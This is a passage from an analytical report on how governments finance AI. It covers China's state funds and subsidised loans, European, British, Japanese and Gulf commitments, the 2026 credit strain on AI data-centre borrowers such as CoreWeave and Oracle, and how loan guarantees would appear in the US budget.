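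State banks lend far more than the funds invest. The central bank guides some of this lending through relending, in which it lends cheaply to commercial banks that must pass the money on to the kinds of borrower it specifies. Boullenois and colleagues report that the central bank raised its quota for science and technology from 200 billion yuan in 2022 to 1.2 trillion in January 2026, equal to about 8 per cent of new corporate lending. The commercial banks choose the individual borrowers, most of whom have nothing to do with frontier AI.

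The public cost of these loans is the discount on their interest, because borrowers have to repay the principal. A 2025 OECD study, which DiPippo and colleagues cite, found that companies in its international sample borrowed at an average of about 3.2 percentage points below a market rate in 2023. The average for Chinese companies alone may differ. A 3.2-point discount on the whole quota would amount to a subsidy of about 38 billion yuan a year, or 3 per cent of the headline figure.

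China's three big telecom companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, are largely state-owned and build data centres. Researchers at Renmin University expected them and the large private technology companies to invest a combined 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, as reported in China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. The estimate doesn't separate the telecom companies from the private ones. The telecom companies can pay for data centres from revenue and loans. The state pays indirectly if the data centres earn less than other investments would have, because it then receives smaller dividends.

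Cheap power probably matters less than the other channels. A national computing network is meant to use renewable energy in the western provinces, though High Capacity reports that some of the data centres were badly built. Electricity makes up about 7 per cent of a data centre's yearly cost in Epoch AI's model, which uses American prices, so halving the price of electricity would save about 3.5 per cent. The saving would be larger for Chinese data centres if their chips need more power for the same work.

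Since 2021 the central government has moved most industrial users to market prices for electricity and banned special discounts for aluminium smelters. This weakens the assumption that Chinese industry gets cheap power everywhere. Public investment in the grid may help Chinese AI companies more than a discount would, judging by how much money American developers lose waiting for grid connections.

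### Estimates of the total

Bank of America forecast in June 2025 that China would spend $84 billion to $98 billion on AI that year, according to VoxUkraine's *Control, Innovation, and Billions*. Public spending would make up $56 billion (about 400 billion yuan) of this, or 57 to 67 per cent. That is nearly seven times the size of the national AI fund, so it must include much more than central AI funds. Local governments and state companies probably account for most of the public money beyond those funds.

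The Renmin estimate of 490 billion yuan, or about $67 billion, covers investment by companies. It leaves out the science budget and venture funds but includes the state telecom companies, which Bank of America may have counted as public. Adding the two estimates could therefore count some data centres twice. Both are forecasts, and private spending has since grown quickly. Alibaba's 2025 plan averaged about 127 billion yuan a year over three years, but at the rate of its spring 2026 quarter, the company would spend 271 billion a year.

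*Report affirms China's AI rise* (Cheng, 2026) cites a much larger gap from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, a 23-fold American advantage in investment. The index counts private investment in AI companies, so it leaves out most state support. Recorded Future judged in 2025 that government-led AI funding in China probably exceeded that of the US federal and state governments. Both findings can be true because the United States relies heavily on private money.

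Estimates of the total cost of China's industrial policy differ for similar reasons. DiPippo and colleagues compare the Center for Strategic and International Studies' estimate of at least 1.7 per cent of GDP for 2019 with the IMF's estimate of roughly 4 per cent for 2023. The IMF's estimate is higher mainly because the IMF values cheap loans and land more highly, and assumes that unlisted companies get support at the same rate as listed ones.

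On any of these counts, China spends much less on AI than the United States. Bank of America's total for 2025 is less than a third of the $300 billion that American hyperscalers expected to spend that year. Weak revenue is one reason. Chinese companies earn $447 million, or 1.2 per cent, of the $36.4 billion in annual recurring revenue of the world's top 100 AI applications, according to Boullenois and colleagues. Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) argues that private companies will invest too little in AI because most of its benefits go to the rest of the economy. This argument for public funding would apply even if a country had no rival.

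### The laboratories and the state

DeepSeek became one of China's leading laboratories without state investment. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for it entirely until 2026, according to Exame's *Fundo estatal da China quer liderar rodada que deve avaliar DeepSeek* (2026). The state therefore held no shares in DeepSeek when the R1 model made it famous in January 2025.

That changed in June 2026, when DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan, about 20 billion of it from Liang and roughly 30 billion from outside investors, including the state AI fund. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that most investors had to join a partnership that Liang manages and got no voting rights. The state fund was the only exception. It invested directly and kept its voting rights, which gave the state formal influence over the company.

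DeepSeek raised about 100 billion yuan more in October. The battery maker CATL and the technology company Tencent were among the largest investors, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* reports that many of the interested investors had state backing. The state's share of the round is not public.

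Zhipu, now called Z.ai, took state money earlier. In March 2025 it raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors including a fund owned by the city of Hangzhou, according to HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*. A state-backed Beijing investor had joined a 3 billion yuan round three months before. DeepSeek's October round was 25 times as large as those two rounds combined.

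Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance pay for AI mainly from their own businesses and private investors. After Alibaba's profit fell 75 per cent in the spring quarter of 2026, it raised about $10.2 billion by selling shares. The state holds "golden shares" in all three companies, which DiPippo and colleagues describe as stakes of 1 to 2 per cent that come with board seats, vetoes and control over content licences. These stakes bring in almost no money but give officials a say in how the companies are run.

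China's AI companies benefit from public support. Tencent was among the listed companies that received the largest direct grants in 2024, and qualifying technology companies pay 15 per cent corporate tax instead of 25. Laboratories also depend on the state indirectly through chips. DeepSeek's V4 model runs on Huawei chips, and the state's Big Fund has financed SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. A laboratory that cannot freely buy American chips benefits from that investment even if it has no state shareholder.

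### Low yields and limited room

The Chinese government borrows cheaply. Its ten-year bonds yielded less than 2 per cent throughout 2025, while American ten-year bonds mostly yielded more than 4 per cent. A programme worth 1 per cent of China's GDP would cost about 1.4 trillion yuan, and at 2 per cent the interest would be 28 billion yuan a year. In 2025 the central government provided more than ten times that amount to subsidise people who traded in old cars and appliances.

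Yields on Chinese government bonds are low partly because capital controls make it hard for households to invest abroad, which keeps much of their savings in Chinese banks. The largest banks are state-owned and buy large amounts of government bonds. Weak demand for private loans also leaves banks with more money to lend to the government.

A low yield can also be a sign of a weak economy. If prices fall by 1 per cent a year, a loan at 2 per cent costs the borrower 3 per cent in real terms. Tax revenue grows slowly when prices and incomes do. DiPippo and colleagues find that government revenue, including land sales, has been flat in yuan since 2020. Boullenois and colleagues put revenue without land sales at 15.4 per cent of GDP in 2025, less than half the OECD average.

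China's government deficit is much larger than the official figure. DiPippo and colleagues put it at 9 per cent of GDP in 2025 after combining the main budget with the government funds that receive land revenue. The IMF's figure is 14.3 per cent because it also counts off-budget borrowing, including by companies that local governments set up to borrow for them.

Local governments have the least room to borrow, although they pay for much of China's industrial policy. They used to raise large sums by selling land to property developers. In 2020 the central government restricted developers' debt, and the resulting property slump cost local governments much of that income. By 2023 fewer than a third of guidance funds had met their fundraising targets. The finance minister has put local governments' hidden debt at more than 14 trillion yuan at the end of 2023, about a tenth of GDP.

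In late 2025 the NDRC said it had arranged another 500 billion yuan for local governments. China Daily's *New financial tool spurs tech projects* (2025) reports that the money fell within the existing legal limit on borrowing.

Using state banks to keep credit cheap also has a cost. By December 2025, 58 per cent of bank loans carried interest at or below the benchmark rate of 3 per cent, more than twice the share in 2020–21. Bank profits weakened that year even though major banks received 520 billion yuan of new capital. If cheap loans to technology companies go bad, the state may have to provide more capital.

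The central government could borrow much more, but it has chosen to keep the deficit roughly steady as a share of GDP. DiPippo and colleagues point out that it can issue more bonds and that state banks raise trillions of yuan every year with its implicit backing. At 2 per cent interest, it could afford to borrow for a large AI project, but the money is also needed for pressing problems such as local debts and weak consumer spending. More borrowing also would not let China buy the advanced chips that the United States refuses to sell.

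### Does Chinese spending follow American moves?

The timing of the Big Fund is only weak evidence that Chinese spending responds to American policy. Its three phases began five years apart, in 2014, 2019 and 2024, while broad American controls on advanced chips began in October 2022. Fortune (2024) suggests the controls as a possible motive for the third phase, and they may have made it larger, but China would probably have launched it anyway.

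The AI fund looks more like a reaction to US chip controls, though its date alone doesn't show that the controls caused it. The authorities approved the fund on 17 January 2025, according to The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running*, and Verdict notes that the United States had just tightened the controls. But officials would normally need more than a few weeks to arrange a fund of this size. Neither DeepSeek's release of R1 nor President Trump's announcement of Stargate can have prompted the fund, because they came three and four days after its approval.

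In January 2025, before Stargate was announced, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for reforming government funds. Chinese planners announced the venture guidance fund in March, six weeks after Stargate. Here too, the evidence shows only the timing, not whether Stargate prompted the fund.

Local governments issued 584 policies with AI in the title in 2025, up from 235 in 2024. The increase followed the success of R1, a Chinese model, at least as closely as it followed any American release. Officials may have been trying to copy that success, although American models and rising commercial use could also explain their interest.

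The amounts spent are stronger evidence that China is not simply matching American spending. Government grants disclosed by listed companies fell from about 240 billion yuan in 2022 to 182 billion in 2025, while the United States was tightening its chip controls and American companies were spending far more on AI. China's science and technology budget grew by around 5 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, and the government planned a 7.1 per cent rise for 2026, far below the 84 per cent growth in the American hyperscalers' capital spending. Some Chinese support moved from grants to loans and funds, but the central bank's technology relending began in April 2022, six months before the broad chip controls.

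American policy has had a clearer effect on what China buys. The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026) reports that, according to the state-backed investment bank China International Capital Corporation, Chinese AI investment has focused on chips and other basic technologies because access to advanced ones is restricted. US export controls make foreign chips harder to get, so the state has a direct reason to pay for domestic production. China already wanted its own chip industry before 2022, and the controls strengthened that aim.

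Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* that export controls are also pushing planners to get more out of existing hardware. The plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, calls for a national network that sends computing work to underused data centres, and seeks to stop local officials from wasting money on badly planned new ones.

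## What Europe, Britain, Japan and the Gulf states have committed

No other government can rely on companies the size of the American hyperscalers or on a system of state banks and funds like China's. The European Union, Britain, Japan and the Gulf monarchies have mostly paid for one part of the AI supply chain or bought shares in laboratories abroad.

### The EU's €200 billion

The European Commission launched InvestAI in February 2025 to mobilise €200 billion. Commission President von der Leyen said in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* that companies and investors had pledged €150 billion, and she offered to add €50 billion. The companies included Airbus, Volkswagen and the French AI laboratory Mistral, according to Fortune (2025). The €50 billion was a target with no new appropriation behind it. The first public money was to come from existing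 research and digital programmes, and member states could add regional development funds, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025).

The most concrete part of InvestAI was €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing sites for training and running AI models. By July 2026, when the EU's supercomputing body EuroHPC opened bidding, the total had grown to about €30 billion for up to seven sites, with €10 billion from Brussels and member states and €20 billion from private investors (Stan 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*).

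According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, the EU can give each of up to four medium-sized sites as much as €100 million in a first phase and €400 million in a second. Each of up to three large sites can get twice as much. If all seven go ahead and receive the maximum, the EU would pay €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. EU law calls for other members of EuroHPC to at least match any extra EU money for the sites, which accounts for the remaining €5 billion of the plan.

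| Source | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, first phase | €1 billion | Firm |
| EU, second phase | €4 billion | Depends on the EU budget from 2028, which member states have not agreed |
| National governments | €5 billion | Still arranging their contributions |
| Private investors | €20 billion or more | Hoped for |

EuroHPC has signed no contracts because the bidding is still open. It gave bidders for the medium-sized sites until February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). Bidders for the large sites have until 30 December (El Derecho, *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the delay very regrettable and said member states had asked for it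 so that they could arrange their financing (ECO, *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026)).

The public money will buy computing time from the finished sites, so a consortium must first raise the money for construction. Only the first phase offers it a firm purchase commitment to borrow against. The supercomputing engineer Lockwood calculates that the consortium must provide 66 per cent of the capital and all the running costs. According to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, the public share covers only the chips, so it would be well below a third of the full cost.

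Bidders also doubt that they will find enough customers. The Commission received 77 proposals in 2025, but by June 2026 only about ten groups were likely to bid, according to The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*. Deutsche Telekom wanted industry and governments to guarantee demand before it would take part. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, says Europe has only one leading laboratory, Mistral, and so has no single customer large enough to keep a site busy. Even if all €30 billion (about $35 billion) arrives, it will equal roughly six weeks of Amazon's capital spending at its third-quarter rate.

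### France's €109 billion

President Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France at the same summit in February 2025. Most of it was foreign or private money for data centres. The United Arab Emirates promised €30 billion to €50 billion of its own public money, and the Canadian investor Brookfield promised €20 billion.

French public spending is much smaller. Clubic's *Sommet de Paris sur l'IA* (2026) lists €554 million over five years for Alice Recoque, a supercomputer that France is building with EuroHPC, and €10 million for 23 early-stage projects. The state investment bank Bpifrance is also partnering with Nvidia, Mistral and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX on a campus at Fouju, near Paris. Alliancy's *La France s'impose dans la bataille européenne des infrastructures d'IA* (2026) puts the first phase at €7.5 billion to €8.5 billion, a mix of French public, Emirati public and private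 money.

France mainly offers land and electricity. A year after the summit, officials had identified 63 sites, and operators had started or planned work at 26 of them, according to LeMagIT's *Datacenters pour l'IA*. The government and the grid operator promise to connect five priority sites within three to four years. These measures cost the government little, which helps because its deficit is above 5 per cent of GDP.

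Later French announcements overlap with the €109 billion. In 2026 the Japanese investment company SoftBank committed €45 billion, which could rise to €75 billion, as part of an official total of €93 billion for all industries (The Paypers' *SoftBank commits EUR 75 bln to French AI data centres* (2026)). Chang (2026) counts over €110 billion for AI and data centres alone (*France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*). Alliancy notes that investors had already announced some of the 2026 projects, so adding the totals would count them twice.

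### Britain's programmes and its fiscal rules

Britain has committed about £2.2 billion of public money in three announcements. The first was the £500 million Sovereign AI fund, which ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains* describes as a venture capital fund inside the government. It invests in British AI companies and gives them time on state supercomputers.

The second is the £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan of June 2026, set out in the science ministry's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. It includes £750 million for a national supercomputer due in 2030, of which £400 million is for next-generation chips. The government has promised to spend £150 million of that on novel chips, so that start-ups have a buyer before their products are proven. Another £120 million pays for chip development. The plan reaches £1.1 billion if it also counts £80 million for skills, some of it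 from earlier programmes, and up to £150 million that the state-owned British Business Bank would invest in a private fund.

Britain's third commitment was a package announced in October 2026. The items in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) total £621 million, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Two-thirds is for security, including £165 million for protection against biological threats and £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Only £60 million goes to the Sovereign AI Fund. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million more in computing credits and other non-cash help.

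Britain's fiscal rules affect the form of this support. ABC Money's *Healey Fiscal Discipline Speech Sets Up October Budget Battle* (2026) describes the two main rules, which the government must meet by 2029–30. The current budget must be in surplus, with revenue covering day-to-day spending, including debt interest. Public sector net financial liabilities must also be falling as a share of GDP. This measure is the state's debts and other financial obligations minus its financial assets, such as shares and loans it has made.

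Suppose the government borrows £500 million at 5.33 per cent, the ten-year yield on Budget day. The interest is about £27 million a year whatever the government buys. If it buys shares in AI companies, its net liabilities stay the same, because its financial assets rise by as much as its debt. If it buys a supercomputer, its net liabilities rise by £500 million, because a computer is not a financial asset. The second rule therefore favours investing in companies over buying compute.

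Chancellor John Healey used this feature on a larger scale in the Budget of 28 October. He confirmed £15.4 billion more for the National Wealth Fund and £5 billion for the British Business Bank, both of which invest in many industries besides AI. In *Wary Chancellor presents a 'Ming vase Budget'*, Jessop defends the accounting as transparent but objects that "more borrowing is still more borrowing".

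The Budget otherwise left little room for new programmes. The margin by which the government expects to meet its rule on the current budget fell from £23.6 billion to £15 billion, mainly because the war with Iran raised interest costs. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, expects debt interest to rise from £109 billion in 2025–26 to £160 billion in 2031–32, according to ABC Money's *Debt interest bill set to reach £160bn as gilt yields rise* (2026). It also estimates that a one-percentage-point change in interest rates would change borrowing by £16 billion, slightly more than the margin.

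Borrowing the £2.2 billion for AI would cost about £117 million a year, or 0.1 per cent of the interest bill. Britain could afford a larger programme if ministers made it a priority. The same Budget provided £2.6 billion for household energy payments, more than four times the October AI package. High yields restrain AI spending mainly by raising the cost of older debt, which leaves every department competing for less money.

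### Japan

Japan has promised far more than Britain relative to the size of its economy, even though its gross public debt is roughly 230 per cent of GDP. In November 2024 the government announced more than ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) of support for chips and AI up to fiscal 2030. About ¥6 trillion was for grants and research contracts, and about ¥4 trillion was for investments and loan guarantees. The government hoped this would lead to ¥50 trillion of public and private investment over ten years.

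Most of Japan's support so far has gone to chip factories. The largest recipients are Rapidus, a new company that aims to mass-produce advanced chips in Hokkaido from 2027, and the Kumamoto plants of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Japan already has strong suppliers of chipmaking equipment and materials, but its AI laboratories are well behind the leaders.

Ten-year Japanese government bond yields were about 1 per cent when the government announced the plan, and passed 2 per cent in December 2025 for the first time since 2006. If Japan borrowed the full ¥10 trillion, the rise would increase the annual interest from ¥100 billion to ¥200 billion. Japan also has roughly ¥1,100 trillion of bonds outstanding. Once the government has refinanced them all, one extra percentage point would cost ¥11 trillion a year, more than the minimum it promised for chips and AI over the whole period.

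Despite the higher yields, the cabinet approved a draft budget that same month with about ¥1.2 trillion for chips and AI, nearly four times the amount in the previous year's initial budget. Part of the increase was money moved from supplementary budgets. Of the ¥1.2 trillion, about ¥390 billion was for Japanese AI models, data and robotics.

### The Gulf's sovereign wealth funds

A sovereign wealth fund invests a state's savings, which in the Gulf come mostly from oil and gas. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) uses the term "state-corporate fusion" for governments that build AI through investment funds and state-owned companies, as China does. The Gulf funds fit that description, but they put much of their money into American laboratories.

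When a fund buys $10 billion of shares in a laboratory, it uses cash or sells other assets. The state needs no new debt or taxes, but it gives up the return on the assets it would otherwise have owned. If safe bonds pay 5 per cent, that return is $500 million a year, and if yields rise to 7 per cent, it is $700 million on a new purchase of the same size. Higher interest rates therefore make AI investments more expensive even for a state without debt, though they do not force it to cut other spending.

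Oil revenue limits how much the Gulf sovereign wealth funds can invest. When it falls, the funds receive less new money, and governments may withdraw money from them to cover budget deficits. Saudi Arabia has run deficits in recent years, and both its government and its Public Investment Fund sell bonds, so part of its AI spending in effect depends on borrowing. The funds also hold property and stakes in private companies that they cannot sell quickly at a good price.

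Gulf funds have invested in several of the leading laboratories. MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the Qatar Investment Authority has backed Anthropic and xAI. Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026. In 2024 the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, so the money went to FTX's creditors rather than to Anthropic.

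The Gulf states need US approval to buy chips for their domestic data centres. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed Humain and the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, less than half the minimum for a European gigafactory. The UAE has also agreed to invest in American data centres in return for access to chips.

### Cost, size or access?

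The commitments cover different periods and purposes, so the shares below are only a rough guide:

| State | Commitment | Share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| EU | €10 billion of public money for gigafactories, only €1 billion of EU money firm | 0.05% |
| France | €109 billion of pledges, mostly private or foreign | 3.6% |
| Britain | £2.2 billion of public money over several years | 0.07% |
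| Japan | ¥10 trillion of public support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030 | 1.6% |
| UAE | Up to $10 billion for OpenAI, under discussion in October 2026 | Nearly 2% |

Borrowing costs explain little of this ranking. Japan's yields were low when it announced its plan, but it kept spending after they doubled. Britain pays the highest rates in the G7 and has committed little, but Germany borrows more cheaply and also has no AI programme on Japan's scale. High rates have affected the form of support more than the amount, as with Britain's preference for financial assets and France's reliance on outside investors.

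A frontier laboratory costs about the same wherever it is, so the size of the economy paying for it matters. Anthropic's compute bill of close to $40 billion a year would be about 7 per cent of the UAE's GDP and 1 per cent of Britain's, but only 0.2 per cent of the EU's. The EU as a whole could afford one, but its own budget is small, and 18 national governments, each with its own parliament and budget calendar, would have to share the cost.

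Access to chips and talent best explains what each government spends money on. Japan supports chipmaking, where it already has strong companies. The UAE has money but no leading laboratory, so it buys shares in American ones and bargains for chips. The EU wants to build computing sites, but it has few laboratories to use them and will depend on American chips. These obstacles would remain even if borrowing were cheaper. Higher borrowing costs could make them worse, especially if the American boom raises interest rates in Europe without bringing it the same growth.

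## Whether governments would rescue AI companies that run short of money

Governments have planned their AI commitments so far, but they could spend far more on unplanned rescues. This could happen if companies that had borrowed to build data centres could no longer pay their lenders, and a government saw their collapse as a victory for its rival. In the last months of 2026, investors began to price in a real possibility that some of the weaker companies would default.

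### How a data centre company runs short

Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 9 per cent to buy chips with a useful life of five years. If the data centre opens on time, the company has five years of income to pay $900 million a year in interest and repay the loan. If the grid connection comes a year late, the company owes the first $900 million before it has earned anything, and the unused chips lose about $2 billion in value. The company may then have to refinance with lenders who know about the delay. If they ask for 16 per cent, the interest rises to $1.6 billion a year, which makes default more likely and gives the next lenders a reason to ask for even more.

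CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power, is close to this position. It buys Nvidia chips, leases space in other companies' data centres for 15 years or more, and rents the computing power to customers such as Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on shorter contracts, according to The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom*. So it has to keep paying its landlords and lenders even if its customers don't renew.

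CoreWeave is losing money even though demand has been strong so far. Its revenue more than doubled to $2.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but it lost $626 million, according to ABC Money's *CoreWeave Credit Default Swaps Hit Record 1,038bp* (2026). *KI-Schulden* (2026) reports that by the end of September it had $46.9 billion of debt and was paying $846 million in interest a quarter. That interest was at least three times the adjusted operating profit CoreWeave had forecast for the quarter, which *CoreWeave Anleihe* (2026) puts at $200 million to $260 million. Some published debt totals are higher because they include leases ($51.6 billion for June) or cover a wider range of liabilities ($72 billion).

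According to *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt* (2026), the company has to repay $4.4 billion by the end of 2026 and another $6.2 billion in 2027, and it plans to invest $35 billion to $39 billion this year. It can do both only if it can keep borrowing.

CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, argues that customers' orders more than cover the company's debts. UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps* cites a Deutsche Bank estimate of more than $100 billion in orders, about two-thirds of them from customers with good credit ratings. But orders bring in revenue rather than profit, and CoreWeave must spend heavily before it can fill them.

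### The strain of late 2026

Investors can insure a bond against default with a credit default swap. The buyer pays an annual premium, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. At 1,314 basis points, insuring $1 million of debt costs $131,400 a year. Premiums for three AI borrowers rose quickly during the autumn:

| Borrower | Mid-October | 25 November | Implied chance of default within five years |
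|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 1,038 basis points | 1,314 | 67% |
| SoftBank | 424 | 501 | 34% |
| Oracle | 288 | 356 | 26% |

The last column shows the approximation 1 − e^(−5s/0.6), where s is the annual premium and lenders are assumed to recover 40 per cent of their money. These percentages probably overstate the true risk, because sellers of insurance charge extra for bearing it. Few investors trade these contracts, so a handful of deals can move the price.

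CoreWeave's bonds fell too. On 25 November, its bond maturing in 2031 sold for 74 cents on the dollar, a price at which buyers would earn 17.9 per cent a year if the company paid in full. On 1 December the same bond yielded 16.2 per cent, compared with 8.7 per cent for an Oracle bond and 5.5 per cent for an Amazon one, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031* (2026). Government borrowing costs do not explain the autumn's rise in yields, because the yield on ten-year Treasuries fell slightly between mid-October and late November.

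Oracle's difficulties show how a delay in opening a data centre can hurt lenders. It borrowed $38 billion for data centres in Texas and Wisconsin and expected the Wisconsin site to open by 2028, but state regulators have put off approving the power supply. The site may not open until 2029, a year before the debt falls due, and some of that debt has traded at around 90 cents on the dollar. Debt for another Oracle project, in New Mexico, has sold for about 80 cents.

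SoftBank paid nearly 10 per cent on $11 billion of new debt in September, just before it completed a further $30 billion investment in OpenAI, so its lenders depend heavily on how OpenAI does. In early December Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* relayed a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion, about 20 per cent below its target, and that the company had cut its planned fundraising from at least $30 billion to $20 billion. But OpenAI is not about to run out of money. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* reports that the company says it has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet.

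Investors have become much choosier about whom they lend to, but they are still financing the buildout, and the strongest hyperscalers still borrow on good terms. Amazon paid 5.5 per cent, only about 0.6 percentage points more than the US government was paying to borrow for a similar period. Over three months, the extra yield on Oracle's bonds grew by 178 basis points, compared with only 15 for the bonds of four large competitors. Goldman Sachs counted five AI-related bond issues worth $67 billion in little more than a week from 29 October, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*.

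That could change if AI revenue disappoints more widely. The consultancy Gartner estimates that data centre operators need $8.5 trillion through 2030, while AI will bring in $3.6 trillion, and expects over 80 per cent of companies like CoreWeave to stop operating independently (The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave's Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*). The $8.5 trillion includes a 12 per cent return for investors, so part of the shortfall would reduce their profits without leaving bills unpaid.

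### Circular financing

One company's failure could spread to others because AI companies invest in, lend to and buy from one another. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined 14 such deals, all made since 2023, in its Global Financial Stability Report of October 2026. According to Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue*, they involved about $300 billion of share purchases, $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion of promised future purchases. These sums can't be added together because the same dollar may be counted in two of them.

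Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of shares in a laboratory and guarantees $10 billion of its loans, and the laboratory promises to buy $30 billion of computing from the cloud company. If the laboratory fails, the shares become worthless, the lenders claim on the guarantee, and the cloud company loses the expected sales, all in the same month. The IMF calls this wrong-way risk. Investors in the 14 deals were generally in good financial health, but the money and promises were concentrated among a few weaker companies.

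Nvidia has taken on much of the risk that AI companies will run short of money. It has promised that until April 2032 it will buy any computing power CoreWeave can't sell, and its accounts list up to $118 billion of guarantees. Private guarantors would therefore take losses before any government did, but Nvidia would face claims on its guarantees just as its chip sales fell.

The IMF has become more worried about the financial risks of the AI boom within a year. In October 2025 its then chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that the boom relied mainly on shareholders' money, so a market fall would not necessarily spread through the financial system (Realtid's *IMF*). In April 2026 the IMF still thought circular financing had a modest effect on financial stability. By October it listed an AI-driven market fall among the three main risks that could set off market turmoil. One example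 it gave was Situational Awareness, the hedge fund founded by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which had to sell assets in July after losses on AI investments made with borrowed money.

Even so, the IMF's estimate of the wider damage is fairly small. In its scenario, a reversal of AI investment lowers world GDP by up to 0.4 per cent by 2028. By comparison, the American economy shrank by about 4 per cent in the recession of 2007–09. If the scenario is roughly right, a government would find it hard to justify a rescue on economic grounds alone and would have to rely on the argument about rivals.

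### How a guarantee appears in the budget

A loan guarantee is probably the easiest form of rescue to get through a legislature. The government promises to repay the debt if the company can't, so the private lender bears little risk and accepts an interest rate close to the government's own.

A contract with a strong customer can similarly lower a company's borrowing costs. According to *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, CoreWeave borrowed $4.35 billion in early December against chips that serve a contract with Meta, at about 3 percentage points above the benchmark rate, while its unsecured bonds yielded close to 18 per cent.

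Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, the US budget records a guarantee at its expected cost when the lender pays out the loan. Officials estimate the defaults, subtract fees and whatever they expect to recover, and convert the result into today's money at the Treasury's own interest rate. Suppose the government guarantees $100 billion of AI debt, with a 20 per cent chance of default and 40 per cent recovered after one. Leaving aside fees and the timing of payments:

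Expected cost = $100 billion × 0.20 × (1 − 0.40) = $12 billion

Loss if default comes = $100 billion × (1 − 0.40) = $60 billion

On a single loan the government never actually loses $12 billion. It loses either nothing or $60 billion. Compared with a grant or a direct loan of the same size, the guarantee also postpones the borrowing:

| Form of support | Cost recorded at the start | Treasury borrowing at the start | Loss if the company defaults |
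|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion, spent either way |
| Direct loan | $12 billion | $100 billion | $60 billion |
| Guarantee | $12 billion | None | $60 billion |

The guarantee adds $12 billion to the recorded deficit, but the Treasury doesn't need to sell bonds for it, because the money moves into a reserve account inside the government. If the company defaults, the Treasury has to raise up to $100 billion to pay the lenders and may wait years to recover the $40 billion. The budget then records the remaining $48 billion of the loss. Congress doesn't vote on that sum, because the 1990 law provides money for such revisions in advance.

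This makes guarantees attractive when deficits are high. Members of Congress who could not approve $100 billion in spending might approve $12 billion, and the guarantee does not raise the government's interest bill unless the company defaults. Officials can reduce the recorded cost to zero by charging the company a $12 billion fee, but a company that needs rescuing would probably be unable to pay it.

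The main objection is that $12 billion is too low a price for the risk. AI companies would probably default when share prices and tax revenue were also falling, which is the worst time for a government to pay. Private insurers charge extra for that risk. In late November, insuring $100 billion of Oracle's debt would have cost about $3.6 billion a year, or nearly $18 billion over five years if Oracle didn't default. The Congressional Budget Office publishes alternative estimates that include such a charge, but the official budget leaves it out.

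Circular financing makes the average an even less reliable estimate of the actual loss. At the same odds, guaranteeing all $650 billion of debt in the IMF's 14 deals would have an expected cost of $78 billion. If the borrowers failed independently, the government's actual loss might be fairly close to that. But they depend on the same few customers, so the government would be more likely to lose either very little or a great deal, up to $390 billion.

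### The argument over a federal backstop

At a Wall Street Journal conference in November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of a federal "backstop" that would make it cheaper to finance chips and let the company borrow a larger share of their price. She withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure. Sam Altman then said that the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres, although it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories.

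David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, reasoning that the United States had at least five frontier AI companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. That is a good argument against rescuing a single badly run company, but it would be much weaker if several failed together because they shared customers and lenders.

Alex Karp, the chief executive of the military software company Palantir, warned in March 2026 of nationalisation driven more by politics than by debt. He said technology companies that eliminated white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military should expect the government to take over their technology.

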